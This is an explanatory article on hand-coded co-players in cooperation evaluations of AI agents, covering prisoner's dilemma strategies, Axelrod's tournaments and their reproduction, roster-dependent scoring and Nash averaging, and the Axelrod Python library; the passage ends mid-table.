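# Hand-coded co-players in evaluations of cooperation

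## What scripted co-players are and how they are used to test cooperation

A scripted co-player is a program that plays a game by rules a person has coded. To test whether an AI agent cooperates, researchers have it play with or against such a program and record the agent's actions. The practice goes back to computer tournaments around 1980 and is still common, both for language models and for agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward).

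For example, a language model might play a ten-round match against tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates in round 1 and then copies the other player's previous move. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0. If the model defects only in rounds 4 and 10, tit-for-tat defects only in round 5, and the model wins 31 to 26.

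An evaluator can explain every move the tit-for-tat program makes, so only the model's choices need interpreting. The program defected in round 5, for example, only because the model had defected in round 4. The model lost a point by defecting in round 4, since it earned 5 and then 0 when it would have earned 3 and 3 by cooperating in both rounds. It gained two points by defecting in round 10, because the program had no round left in which to respond.

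Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran matches of this form with 25 language models and 13 fixed strategies, and told the models the number of rounds in advance. He says he used fixed strategies so that every model would face the same opponent behaviour, and differences between models could not come from opponents that adapt. The opponents follow the same rules against every model, but their moves still vary, since tit-for-tat, for example, treats a defector differently from a cooperator.

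The agent under test is the agent whose cooperative behaviour the evaluator wants to measure. Any other player it meets, partner or opponent, is a co-player. A co-player is scripted if a person wrote its decision rule as code rather than deriving it from data or reward. "Hand-coded" and "rule-based" mean the same thing. The roster is the full set of co-players in one evaluation and the weight each carries in the average. The nearest published term is "background population", which *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes as a reference set of co-players. *Melting Pot 2.0* is a suite of multi-agent test games.

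### Co-players that nobody scripted

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) reviews work on agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. It lists three sources for the kinds of teammate such an agent should expect: a human expert specifies them, an algorithm learns them from data, or reinforcement learning produces them. Scripted co-players are the kind that a human expert specifies.

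In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained co-players with reinforcement learning because it saves human labour in making new tests. However, nobody can tell why a trained co-player moved as it did by inspecting its neural network.

Imitation models are learned from data and predict what a person would do next, but they can also include scripted rules. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen of the cooking game described below, and fitted imitation models to them. The models sometimes got stuck repeating one action, so the researchers added a hand-written rule that makes a stuck model act at random.

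Prompted language models are a newer choice of co-player. A person writes the prompt, but it does not determine the model's moves. For example, *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) covers language models that have to adapt to one another in ordinary language, with no shared training or agreed protocol.

People are the co-players that matter most, but their behaviour is hard to hold constant. In the experiment behind *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of their decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when partners were shuffled. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) first tried to measure robustness by pairing their agents with real people. Human behaviour varied so much that they could learn little without huge samples, so they turned to hand-designed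 tests.

### The prisoner's dilemma and five classic strategies

The game in the opening match is the prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the payoff to the row player, with the customary letters.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, state that these numbers must satisfy T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The first condition creates the dilemma. A player always scores more by defecting (5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each.

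The second condition matters once the game repeats. Two players who take turns exploiting each other each earn an average of (T + S)/2 per round. With the usual numbers that is 2.5, less than the 3 from steady cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) gives a slightly weaker version of the condition, which also allows the two averages to be equal.

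Evaluators do not always respect the condition. One of the variants that Affonso used raises the temptation to 7, so that alternating players average 3.5 and beat steady cooperators; in another, with a temptation of 6, the two patterns tie. A pair of agents that found the alternating solution in the first variant would earn the most available to both and register a cooperation rate of only 50%. (The cooperation rate is the share of an agent's moves that are cooperative, averaged over the roster it met.)

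Five strategies recur in nearly every roster for this game:

- Always cooperate: cooperate in every round.
- Always defect: defect in every round.
- Tit-for-tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's previous move.
- Grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for the rest of the match.
- Win-stay lose-shift: cooperate first, then cooperate if both players made the same move in the previous round and defect if they did not.

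The last program is named for how it responds to payoffs. It repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0. Grim trigger predates computer tournaments. The mathematician John Nash described it in comments on an early report about the game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning both of Robert Axelrod's tournaments, as he recounts on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site*.

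When both players know which round is the last, standard theory predicts defection throughout. In a ten-round game, nobody can punish a defection in round 10, so both players defect there. Cooperating in round 9 then can't change what happens in round 10, so they defect in round 9 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument assumes that the opponent reasons the same way, but tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 14 points over ten rounds, while cooperating nine times and then defecting once earns 32. An agent that defects from the start may have learned the theoretical argument well and still play badly against tit-for-tat.

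### When the question is coordination

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In a common-payoff game all players receive the same reward, so an agent that wants reward has no reason to withhold help, and the evaluator learns whether it can coordinate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked as common-payoff games, and points out that problems of trust and commitment arise only where motives are mixed. A good score in Overcooked is therefore weak evidence about how an agent behaves when it could gain by letting its partner down.

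A co-player's mistakes also help an agent in competition but hurt it in teamwork. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small decision trees. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when its human opponent makes a mistake. In the common-payoff game, the agent assumes its partner will play sensibly and aims for 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1. Planning for the worst case protects an agent against any opponent, but an agent with a partner has no such protection and has to work out whom it is playing with.

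They built their version of Overcooked, based on the video game, to make this hard. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions into a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever it faces, and the two cannot occupy the same spot. In their experiments a game lasted 400 timesteps. Some kitchens are so cramped that the cooks collide, and one kitchen divides the work so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. The game is still in use, and *CooT* (2025) has human participants play it with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. A simple scripted partner only places onions. An agent that notices this will take over the dishes and deliveries, while one that doesn't will queue at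 the onion dispenser as finished soup sits in the pot.

### Scores that depend on the roster

Write u(a, j) for the points that agent a earns with co-player j, and w_j for the weight of that co-player, with the weights adding up to 1. The usual score is the roster average:

average(a) = Σ_j w_j · u(a, j)

Leibo and colleagues use a general form of the same idea. Their background population is a probability distribution over co-player policies, and the score is the expected return of the agents under test when they play with co-players drawn from it. A stricter alternative is the roster minimum, the lowest u(a, j) for any co-player j in the roster.

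The five classic strategies can serve as a small roster of co-players. Below, three of them also stand in for the agent under test, over ten rounds and with equal weights.

| Agent under test | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay lose-shift | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 24.0 | 0 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 | 14 | 30 | 23.6 | 10 |
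| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 25.8 | 9 |

The same agents can rank differently depending on which co-players are on the roster. On the full roster, tit-for-tat has the best average score. If tit-for-tat and grim trigger are removed from the roster, always defect leads with an average of 30 points to tit-for-tat's 23, because too few of the remaining co-players punish a defector for long. Ranking by minimum score is just as sensitive to the roster. Always defect ranks first on the full roster, but if it is removed from the co-players, it ranks last as an agent, with a minimum of 14 points against 30 for the other two agents.

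Cooperation rates shift in the same way. A tit-for-tat agent cooperates in 82% of its moves against the full roster, but in 55% against only the always-cooperate and always-defect strategies. Affonso reports cooperation rates across ten different games that range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 met only fixed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played other language models. This difference in rosters can hardly explain such a wide gap, since GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1% of the time even just after its co-player had cooperated. But different rosters could explain a gap of a few points between two models.

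The minimum is also of little use if the roster contains a co-player with whom no agent could succeed. Knott and colleagues observe that a hostile partner in Overcooked could stand at the serving spot, and every agent would then score zero. Similarly, no agent can earn more than 10 in ten rounds against always defect, so tit-for-tat's 9 in the table looks like a failure even though it is close to the best possible score.

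### What makes a roster informative

The value of a score against scripted co-players depends on five properties of the set of co-players: how readable their rules are, how exactly others can repeat the test, how wide a range of behaviour they cover, how easily an agent can exploit them, and how easily a developer can tune an agent to them.

The most obvious advantage of scripted co-players is that their rules are easy to read. In the Python library that Knight and colleagues describe, the decision rule for grim trigger takes three lines, which return D (defect) if the opponent has ever defected and C (cooperate) otherwise. A short accompanying test lists histories of play and the move that should follow each. A scripted cook that has to move around another player needs a longer script, and a reader will predict its behavior less easily.

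Scripting a co-player does not guarantee that its behavior can be repeated. Knight and colleagues reviewed the well-known prisoner's dilemma tournaments and found the full original source code for only one. They also note that some authors revised strategies without changing the names. A co-player that cooperates at random half the time repeats its moves exactly only if the researcher fixes the random seed.

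Breadth is harder to judge, because a large set of co-players can include many near-copies. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, played language models against 240 classical strategies, while Affonso used 13, but the larger number does not by itself show greater breadth. Even Affonso's 13 include both tit-for-tat and mirror, which copies the opponent's last action, as tit-for-tat does after its first move. An average that weights all 13 equally therefore gives this behaviour about twice the weight it would have if only one of them were included.

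A policy's exploitability is roughly how much an opponent can gain by playing the best response to it, which is the policy that earns the most against that fixed co-player. Over ten rounds, a best response earns 50 points against always cooperate and 32 against tit-for-tat. When a roster has many co-players like always cooperate, a high score may reflect skill at exploiting them, so the evaluator has to look at the moves as well as the points.

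A developer who knows which scripted co-players a test uses can train an agent to do well with exactly those programs. Some research does this as its stated method. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) describes many works that directly train a best response to a set of handcrafted teammate types. Developers can also get this fit without training, by choosing co-players that suit their agent, and Knight and colleagues complain that the creator of a new strategy often picks the opponents for it. Leibo and colleagues warn that a policy that works against a fixed set of co-players may be useless once they change, so they test on held-out co-players, which the agent never encountered in training. This is awkward to arrange with scripts, because the published source code that lets other researchers repeat a test also lets any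 developer train on it.

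## The 63 programs of Axelrod's second tournament

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the two tournaments that made tit-for-tat famous. In both, every program played every other one, so each was both an agent under test and a co-player for the rest. The second tournament is better for judging how much tit-for-tat's success depended on which programs it played, because the code of its 63 programs survives and other researchers have rerun it.

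### The first tournament

Axelrod reported the first tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) and described both tournaments in his book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The first tournament's fourteen entries came from economists, psychologists, mathematicians, political scientists and sociologists, most of whom had published on game theory. Each entry played games of 200 moves against every other entry, a copy of itself, and RANDOM, a program that cooperates half the time. Axelrod ran the round robin five times. With the usual payoffs, two programs that always cooperated with each other earned 600 points each per game, and two that always defected earned 200 each.

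The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat, which came first with an average score of 504.5. Axelrod found that a single property, which he called being nice, separated the high scorers from the low ones. A nice program is never the first to defect, not counting defections in the last few moves. The eight nice entries took the first eight places, with averages from 472 to 504, while the best of the others averaged 401.

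Nice programs all earn about 600 points with one another, so their ranking depended on the co-players that were not nice, especially DOWNING. DOWNING continually estimates how often the other player cooperates after DOWNING cooperates and after DOWNING defects, then chooses the move it expects to earn the most points in the long run. It initially assumes that its moves don't affect the other player's, so it defects on the first two moves. Tit-for-tat and the second-placed program responded in a way that led DOWNING to cooperate, and they earned 597 and 601 points with it. The other six nice programs earned between 158 and 309.

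Tit-for-tat would not have won Axelrod's first tournament without DOWNING. With DOWNING removed from Axelrod's table of scores and the averages recalculated, a program by Rudy Nydegger comes first, with about 509 points, and tit-for-tat comes second, with about 498.

Axelrod also tested programs that nobody had entered, and three of them would have won. One was tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row and would have averaged 532 points. Axelrod had mailed it to prospective entrants as a sample of the format. Another, a version of DOWNING that began by assuming that other players do respond, would have averaged 542.

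### The second tournament

Axelrod reports in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) that entrants to the second tournament received a detailed analysis of the first, including the programs that would have won it, and could use those lessons in designing their own. He advertised in small-computer magazines and received 62 entries from six countries. Adding RANDOM brought the field to 63. The contestants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology.

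The rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so entrants could not know in advance when a game would end. Axelrod drew five game lengths at random (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and used them for every pair. The average length was 151 moves, so a program earned an average of 453 points per game when both sides cooperated throughout.

Rapoport was the only person to submit tit-for-tat, and it won again, averaging 434.73 points to 433.88 for the runner-up, a program by Danny Champion. All but one of the top fifteen programs were nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, while only one of the bottom fifteen was.

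The programs that would have won the first tournament did badly in the second. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit-for-two-tats, which came 24th, and both entries of the revised DOWNING finished in the bottom half. Part of the reason was a program called TESTER, which defects on the first move. If the other player ever defects, TESTER cooperates once and then plays tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperates on moves 2 and 3 and then alternates between defecting and cooperating. Because TESTER never defects twice in a row against tit-for-two-tats, tit-for-two-tats never retaliates and earns about 227 points per game, compared with 452 for tit-for-tat, which retaliates on move 2.

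Axelrod credits tit-for-tat's success to four properties combined. It is nice, meaning it never defects first. It retaliates at once, so other players do not gain by exploiting it. It forgives after a single defection, so cooperation can resume. It is also clear, so other players can easily recognise what it does and adjust. Clarity helps only if the co-player adapts to the players it meets, or if the co-player's author expected to meet tit-for-tat and planned for it.

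### Running the programs again

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) set out to repeat the result with the original programs. The source code for the first tournament is lost, but a University of Michigan website still holds all 63 programs from the second, written in Fortran. It does not hold the final code Axelrod used to run the tournament.

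The researchers stripped the web formatting from the file and made as few changes as they could to satisfy a modern compiler. They put each program in its own file and compiled them all into one library. They then wrote a Python adapter that passes six numbers to a program at each move: the opponent's last move, the move number, the two players' scores so far, a random number, and the program's own last move. The program returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. The Axelrod Python library, which several of the same researchers maintain, arranges the matches and adds up the scores.

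In this way they avoided rewriting any strategy from a verbal description. However, the programs in the file differ from the 1980 entries. Some contestants wrote in BASIC, and the file contains only Fortran versions of their programs. Axelrod (1996) also notes in *TourExec-Doc* that he added a line to every program to suit a later compiler and rearranged the logic of one without changing what it computes.

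Several programs use random numbers, and Axelrod's random seed is lost. Knight and colleagues therefore ran the tournament 25,000 times with the same five match lengths. Tit-for-tat had the highest average score and won about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, labeled k42r in the Fortran file, won about 31%, and seven others won the rest. Axelrod had results from only one run, so Borufsen, who came third in 1980, might well have won with a different seed.

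Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat, but it has ways to break out of mutual defection and out of a cycle in which the players take turns defecting. Every 25 moves it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the opponent looks random or mostly defects.

Forty of the 63 programs changed rank in the reproduction, most of them by one to three places. Two moved ten places, with TESTER rising from 46th to 36th and Champion's program falling from 2nd to 12th.

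### The error in Champion's program

Champion's program cooperates for ten moves and plays tit-for-tat for the next fifteen. After that it defects only if the opponent has just defected, the opponent has cooperated in less than 60% of its moves, and a random number between 0 and 1 is higher than that cooperation rate. The program calculates the rate from a count of the opponent's cooperative moves, but the surviving Fortran never sets this count to zero at the start of a match. If many matches run in one session, the count can carry over and make the next opponent look more cooperative than it is. Knight and colleagues added a line that resets the count, and the corrected program finished 12th.

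Nobody knows whether the error affected the result in 1980. If Axelrod ran each match separately, the count started from zero every time and the error had no effect. In his later notes, Axelrod tells users to set the compiler so that a program's variables keep their values from one call to the next. The programs need this setting to count anything during a match, but it also lets a count carry over into the next match. The notes are for a version from the 1990s, but the original set-up may have been different.

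The fall is unlikely to be due to luck. In the 25,000 runs, Champion's program outscored the programs now in second and third place only once. Dividing the 1980 scores by 151 moves gives tit-for-tat 2.879 points per move, compared with 2.878 in the reproduction. Borufsen's program earned 2.859 in 1980 and 2.861 in the reproduction, but Champion's dropped from 2.873 to 2.791. Champion's code, or how it ran, was therefore probably different in 1980.

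The carried-over count may explain the change in ranking, but it could have either helped or hurt the program. A program that overestimates its opponents retaliates less, which restores cooperation with some co-players and loses points to others. Knight and colleagues also tried their own version of the program, written from Axelrod's verbal description, and it did not restore the old ranking either.

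### Why the field suited tit-for-tat

In the reproduced tournament, the programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average. Only those in roughly the bottom seventh of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight and colleagues find this unsurprising because the entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or worked well with it. A program can do well with tit-for-tat only by cooperating with it, which raises tit-for-tat's score. Even TESTER, which looks for players to exploit, stops trying to exploit tit-for-tat as soon as it retaliates. Axelrod allows that tit-for-tat may have succeeded partly because other programs were designed with it in mind.

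Entrants to the second tournament tuned their programs to an agent they expected to meet. This inflates that agent's score just as effectively as a developer tuning an agent to known co-players, which is the usual worry about a known roster. The first tournament also had this problem, because its entrants had read about a preliminary round in which tit-for-tat came second, and many tried to improve on it.

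### Five programs that stand in for 63

Axelrod wanted a simpler account of the scores than a table with 63 rows and 63 columns. He used stepwise regression, a statistical method that picks out the most useful predictors, and found that a program's scores with just five co-players predicted its tournament average T:

T = 120.0 + 0.202·S₆ + 0.198·S₃₀ + 0.110·S₃₅ + 0.072·S₄₆ + 0.086·S₂₇

Here S₆ is the program's score with the co-player that finished sixth, and so on. Number 46 is TESTER, and number 27 is TRANQUILIZER, which cooperates for a dozen or two dozen moves and then defects occasionally. The formula gives about 422 points for tit-for-tat, whose true average was 434.73.

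The predictions correlated with the actual averages at 0.979, so the five scores explained about 96% of the variance. Knight and colleagues refitted the formula to their reproduced scores and explained practically the same share, 95.7%. They also found that a sixth predictor adds little. They give Axelrod's 0.979 as the share of variance explained (R-squared), which would make their own fit slightly worse than his, but in Axelrod's book 0.979 is the correlation and 0.96 is its square.

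A roster of 63 co-players can thus contain a lot of repetition. Much of it comes from the 39 nice entries. Any nice agent earns exactly 453 points with each of them, so the totals of two nice agents can differ only because of their games with the other 24 co-players. Three of the five representatives are also nice, so within that group only TESTER and TRANQUILIZER can give two nice agents different scores.

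Scores against the five representatives could not have identified the winner, however. The formula is usually off by several points, and by 13 for tit-for-tat, which finished less than one point ahead of Champion's program. Testing against five well-chosen co-players would have separated strong programs from weak ones about as well as the full field did. Even all 63 were not enough to settle the order at the very top, since tit-for-tat failed to come first in more than a third of the reproduced runs.

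Axelrod also used the representatives to test how much the result depended on the mix of entries. He treated each one as standing for a group and added a sixth group for whatever the formula left unexplained. He then recalculated the tournament six times, each time giving a different group five times its actual weight. Tit-for-tat won five of these hypothetical tournaments. In the other, it came second to a program by Robert Leyland that had finished 49th in the real tournament.

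Axelrod calls this a very strong result. It is strong evidence that the exact proportions did not matter much. But all six versions reweight the same entries, written by people who all knew about tit-for-tat, so they cannot show how tit-for-tat would do among programs from elsewhere.

### New entrants and noise

Knight and colleagues tested this more directly with the 209 strategies in the Python library that were not in the 1980 field. They added every possible set of one, two, three or four of these to the original 63 and recorded the winner each time.

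| Strategies added | Number of rosters | Tit-for-tat wins | Borufsen's program wins | A newcomer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

The 84.7% is not directly comparable with the 63% from the reproduction, although Knight and colleagues conclude from the two figures that an extra entrant helps tit-for-tat. The 63% is the share of random runs that tit-for-tat won with one fixed roster, while the 84.7% is the share of rosters in which it won (177 of 209), based on scores from matches repeated 250 times. The repetition removes much of the luck that let other programs win single runs. Within the table, tit-for-tat's share falls and then rises again with a fourth newcomer, which Knight and colleagues don't explain.

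The newcomers almost never win, but they change the order of the original programs, mostly by moving Borufsen's ahead of tit-for-tat. Four newcomers are only 6% of a field of 67, so this is a mild test. Knight and colleagues found a larger change when they added a better-chosen set, the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin. Tit-for-tat dropped to fourth, behind Borufsen's program and two generous strategies that sometimes cooperate after a defection. With all 209 library strategies in the field, the best of the 1980 programs came 16th.

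Noise upset the ranking even without new entrants. Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping, so a program that meant to cooperate would defect, or the reverse. In a match of average length, this flips about three of the two players' combined 302 moves.

Three flipped moves are enough to lower tit-for-tat's score. If two copies are cooperating and one move flips to defection, the other copy retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points per move instead of the 3 they get by cooperating. Another flip can restore cooperation or leave both defecting, for 1 point each per move. If the match goes on long enough, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four possible combinations of moves, and the average falls to 2.25.

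Axelrod had seen the same thing in his first tournament. An entry called JOSS played tit-for-tat but defected 10% of the time when tit-for-tat would have cooperated. In one 200-move game, two such defections left JOSS and tit-for-tat defecting on every move after the 25th. They finished with 241 and 236 points, whereas steady cooperation would have earned each of them 600.

With 1% noise, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Several programs from the middle of the ranking moved to the top, and the new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. Borufsen's program, which has a way to escape alternating defection, came tenth, still ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues add that introducing noise is not quite fair to the entrants, many of whom would have included error correction if the rules had mentioned it.

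### Copies in the average, and Nash averaging

All these rankings use a plain average, which gives extra weight to any way of playing that appears in several near-copies. An evaluator can delete the near-copies by hand, but someone has to decide which programs are similar enough to count.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) propose a way to calculate the weights from the scores. Their example has three agents. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. They record each result as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a value of 4.6 means winning about 99 games in 100. Each of the three agents has an average of 0. Then they add an exact copy of C.

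| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against copy of C | Plain average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | −1.15 | 0 |
| **B** | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.15 | 0 |
| **C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Copy of C** | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B now has the highest plain average, but only because the agent it beats appears twice. Nash averaging corrects this with an imaginary game in which two players each choose weights for the agents. If **A** is the table of log-odds and the players choose weights **p** and **q**, the first player receives **p**ᵀ**Aq** and the second loses the same amount. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own weights. The original three agents get a weight of 1/3 each. With the copy of C added, any split of C's third between the two versions is still an equilibrium, so the method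 uses the most even one (the one with maximum entropy), and the weights become 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. An agent's rating is its average score under these weights, **Ap**, which is again 0 for every agent.

The method requires this most even equilibrium to be unique. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) includes a short proof that it is unique in two-player zero-sum games, where any mixture of a player's equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy.

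Balduzzi and colleagues list several drawbacks of the method. The weights depend on which agents and tasks are in the data, and the evaluator can't choose them. They prove that exact copies don't distort the results, but a roster of scripts is more likely to contain near-copies than exact ones, and a small change in the scores can change the weights abruptly. In one of their examples, the weight shifts from an even split between two agents to only one of them.

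The method is also adversarial, which is a serious problem for a test of cooperation. Balduzzi and colleagues have a second version for agents that face a set of tasks, in which one imaginary player picks the agents and the other picks the tasks on which they do worst. This version fits a roster of scripts if the co-players are treated as the tasks. Applied to the ten-round scores of always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat against the five classic strategies, it puts all the weight on always defect as the co-player. The ratings are 10 for always defect, 9 for tit-for-tat and 0 for always cooperate, which is the ranking by minimum score again. Adding a hundred copies of tit-for-tat to the roster would no longer distort the result, but the ratings also leave out anything an agent achieves by cooperating.

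The guarantees fail if the imaginary players instead receive the real payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, because that game is not zero-sum. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that equilibria outside two-player zero-sum games can be very hard to compute, and that there may be several with no clear reason to prefer one. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria.

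Adding copies of an option changes which weights are most even, so picking the most even weights does not solve the problem. If a player can choose between A and B, the most even weights are 1/2 each, but with two extra copies of B they are 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B and its copies combined. Liu and colleagues show that such a shift in the starting point can make a standard method of choosing between equilibria select a different one.

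Researchers have tried to extend the method anyway. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) defines a rating for games with any number of players and any payoffs, but leaves strategies with zero weight unrated. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that this rating does not guarantee protection against copies and defines one that does. Liu and colleagues replaced ordinary entropy with a measure that treats a group of copies as one strategy, and tested it on comparisons of language models' answers to prompts. In these comparisons, the models compete for a judge's preference and have nothing to gain by cooperating.

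## The Axelrod Python library and strategies trained to beat it

Knight and colleagues took the modern strategies they added to Axelrod's field from the Axelrod Python library, a free collection of prisoner's dilemma programs with software for running matches between them. Evaluators can use these programs as scripted co-players instead of writing their own. Researchers have also trained new strategies against the collection, and these outscore nearly all the hand-coded strategies in it.

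### How the library works

The library represents each strategy as a class, a template from which Python makes players. Every such class extends a general class called `Player`. Its author has to write one method, `strategy`, which looks at the match so far and returns C (cooperate) or D (defect). Tit-for-tat takes a few lines:

```python
class TitForTat(Player):
    def strategy(self, opponent):
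        if not self.history:
            return C
        return opponent.history[-1]
```

Here `self.history` lists the player's earlier moves and is empty in the first round, while `opponent.history[-1]` is the opponent's latest move. The Axelrod Python library's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.titfortat* gives a slightly longer version of the same rule to help people new to Python.

Each strategy also has a set of labels, described in the Axelrod Python library's *Classification of strategies*. Memory depth is the number of past rounds a strategy uses. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and infinite for grim trigger, because a defection in any earlier round affects its next move. Other labels record whether a strategy makes random choices, whether it uses the length of the match, and whether it reads or alters its opponent's code. An evaluator can select co-players by label. Filtering for a memory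 depth of 1 returns 33 strategies, and filtering for random choices returns 88.

The library has labels about the opponent's code because some strategies cheat. Mind Bender, for example, replaces its opponent's decision method with one that always cooperates, and then defects. The library also has a check that identifies such strategies as breaking Axelrod's rules, so that organisers can leave them out.

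In the Axelrod Python library, a transformer is a function that takes a strategy and returns a modified one. The library's *Strategy Transformers* lists more than a dozen. One makes a strategy defect in the last two rounds if it knows the length of the match, another flips each move with a chosen probability, and a third adds retaliation, which turns always cooperate into tit-for-tat. Transformers can be stacked and many have numerical settings, so an evaluator could make an unlimited number of co-players. Some of these would be new to any developer, but others would differ only slightly from familiar strategies such as tit-for-tat.

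An evaluator can repeat a match exactly by setting a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. The Axelrod Python library's *Set a random seed* explains that a noisy match needs a seed even if neither strategy is random, because the noise itself is random. A tournament uses the evaluator's seed to generate a separate one for each match, so the results stay the same even if the computer runs the matches in a different order.

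Contributors must supply a test with each strategy. In 2016 the tests ran 99.73% of the library's code, and they now run all of it. But full coverage can't show that a contributor understood somebody else's strategy correctly. For example, the library has two versions of Gradual, which answers repeated defections with longer and longer punishments. The version now called Gradual follows code from a 2018 collection but does not reproduce the results in the 1997 paper that introduced the strategy, so the maintainers kept another version as Original Gradual.

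It can also be hard to tell from the code whether two strategies behave alike. The Axelrod Python library's *Fingerprint* describes two ways to compare their behaviour. In one, the strategy plays a probe, such as tit-for-tat, that cooperates at random with probability x, defects at random with probability y, and otherwise plays normally. The strategy's average scores for many values of x and y form a map of its behaviour. Without the random moves, scores against tit-for-tat would not distinguish always cooperate, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift, which would all earn 3 points per round. The other method records how often the strategy cooperates in each round against 50 random players, each more cooperative than the last. An evaluator could use such fingerprints to find near-copies before averaging scores, though two strategies that match on one probe may still differ on another.

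In their 2016 paper, Knight and colleagues counted 139 strategies from 26 contributors in the Axelrod Python library. The current release, 4.14.0, has over 200. In the documentation, the command that counts the strategies returns 243.

### Strategies trained on the library

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) created new strategies by choosing general forms of program with many adjustable settings and using search algorithms to find the settings, rather than writing decision rules themselves. These strategies are trained, not scripted, but they are in the same library as the scripted ones and an evaluator can use them in the same way.

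The simplest type of strategy is a lookup table. The best one uses six moves: the opponent's first two, the opponent's last two and the player's own last two. That makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the table holds a reply for each. A variant called Gambler holds a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed reply. A finite state machine has a set number of internal states, 16 in the best version. Its current state and the opponent's last move determine its next move and next state. A hidden Markov model is similar but changes state at random. The neural networks take 17 inputs that describe the match, such as each side's total defections, and some have only five nodes in their single hidden layer.

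The training objective was the average payoff against the library's other strategies. An evolutionary algorithm trained every form except Gambler. By default, it starts with 40 candidates and plays each against every opponent many times. It then keeps the ten best, replaces the rest with altered and recombined versions of them, and repeats this for 500 generations. Gambler was trained with a particle swarm algorithm, which moves candidate settings towards the best ones found so far.

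Harper and colleagues then held a tournament with 176 strategies and 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times to average out chance. The strategies had no access to the match length. In a second version, every move had a 5% chance of flipping. The table shows average points per round for some of the leading strategies.

| Strategy | Origin | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | trained without noise | 2.955 | outside the top 15 |
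| Hidden Markov model | trained without noise | 2.954 | 2.392 |
| 16-state machine | trained without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16-state machine | trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
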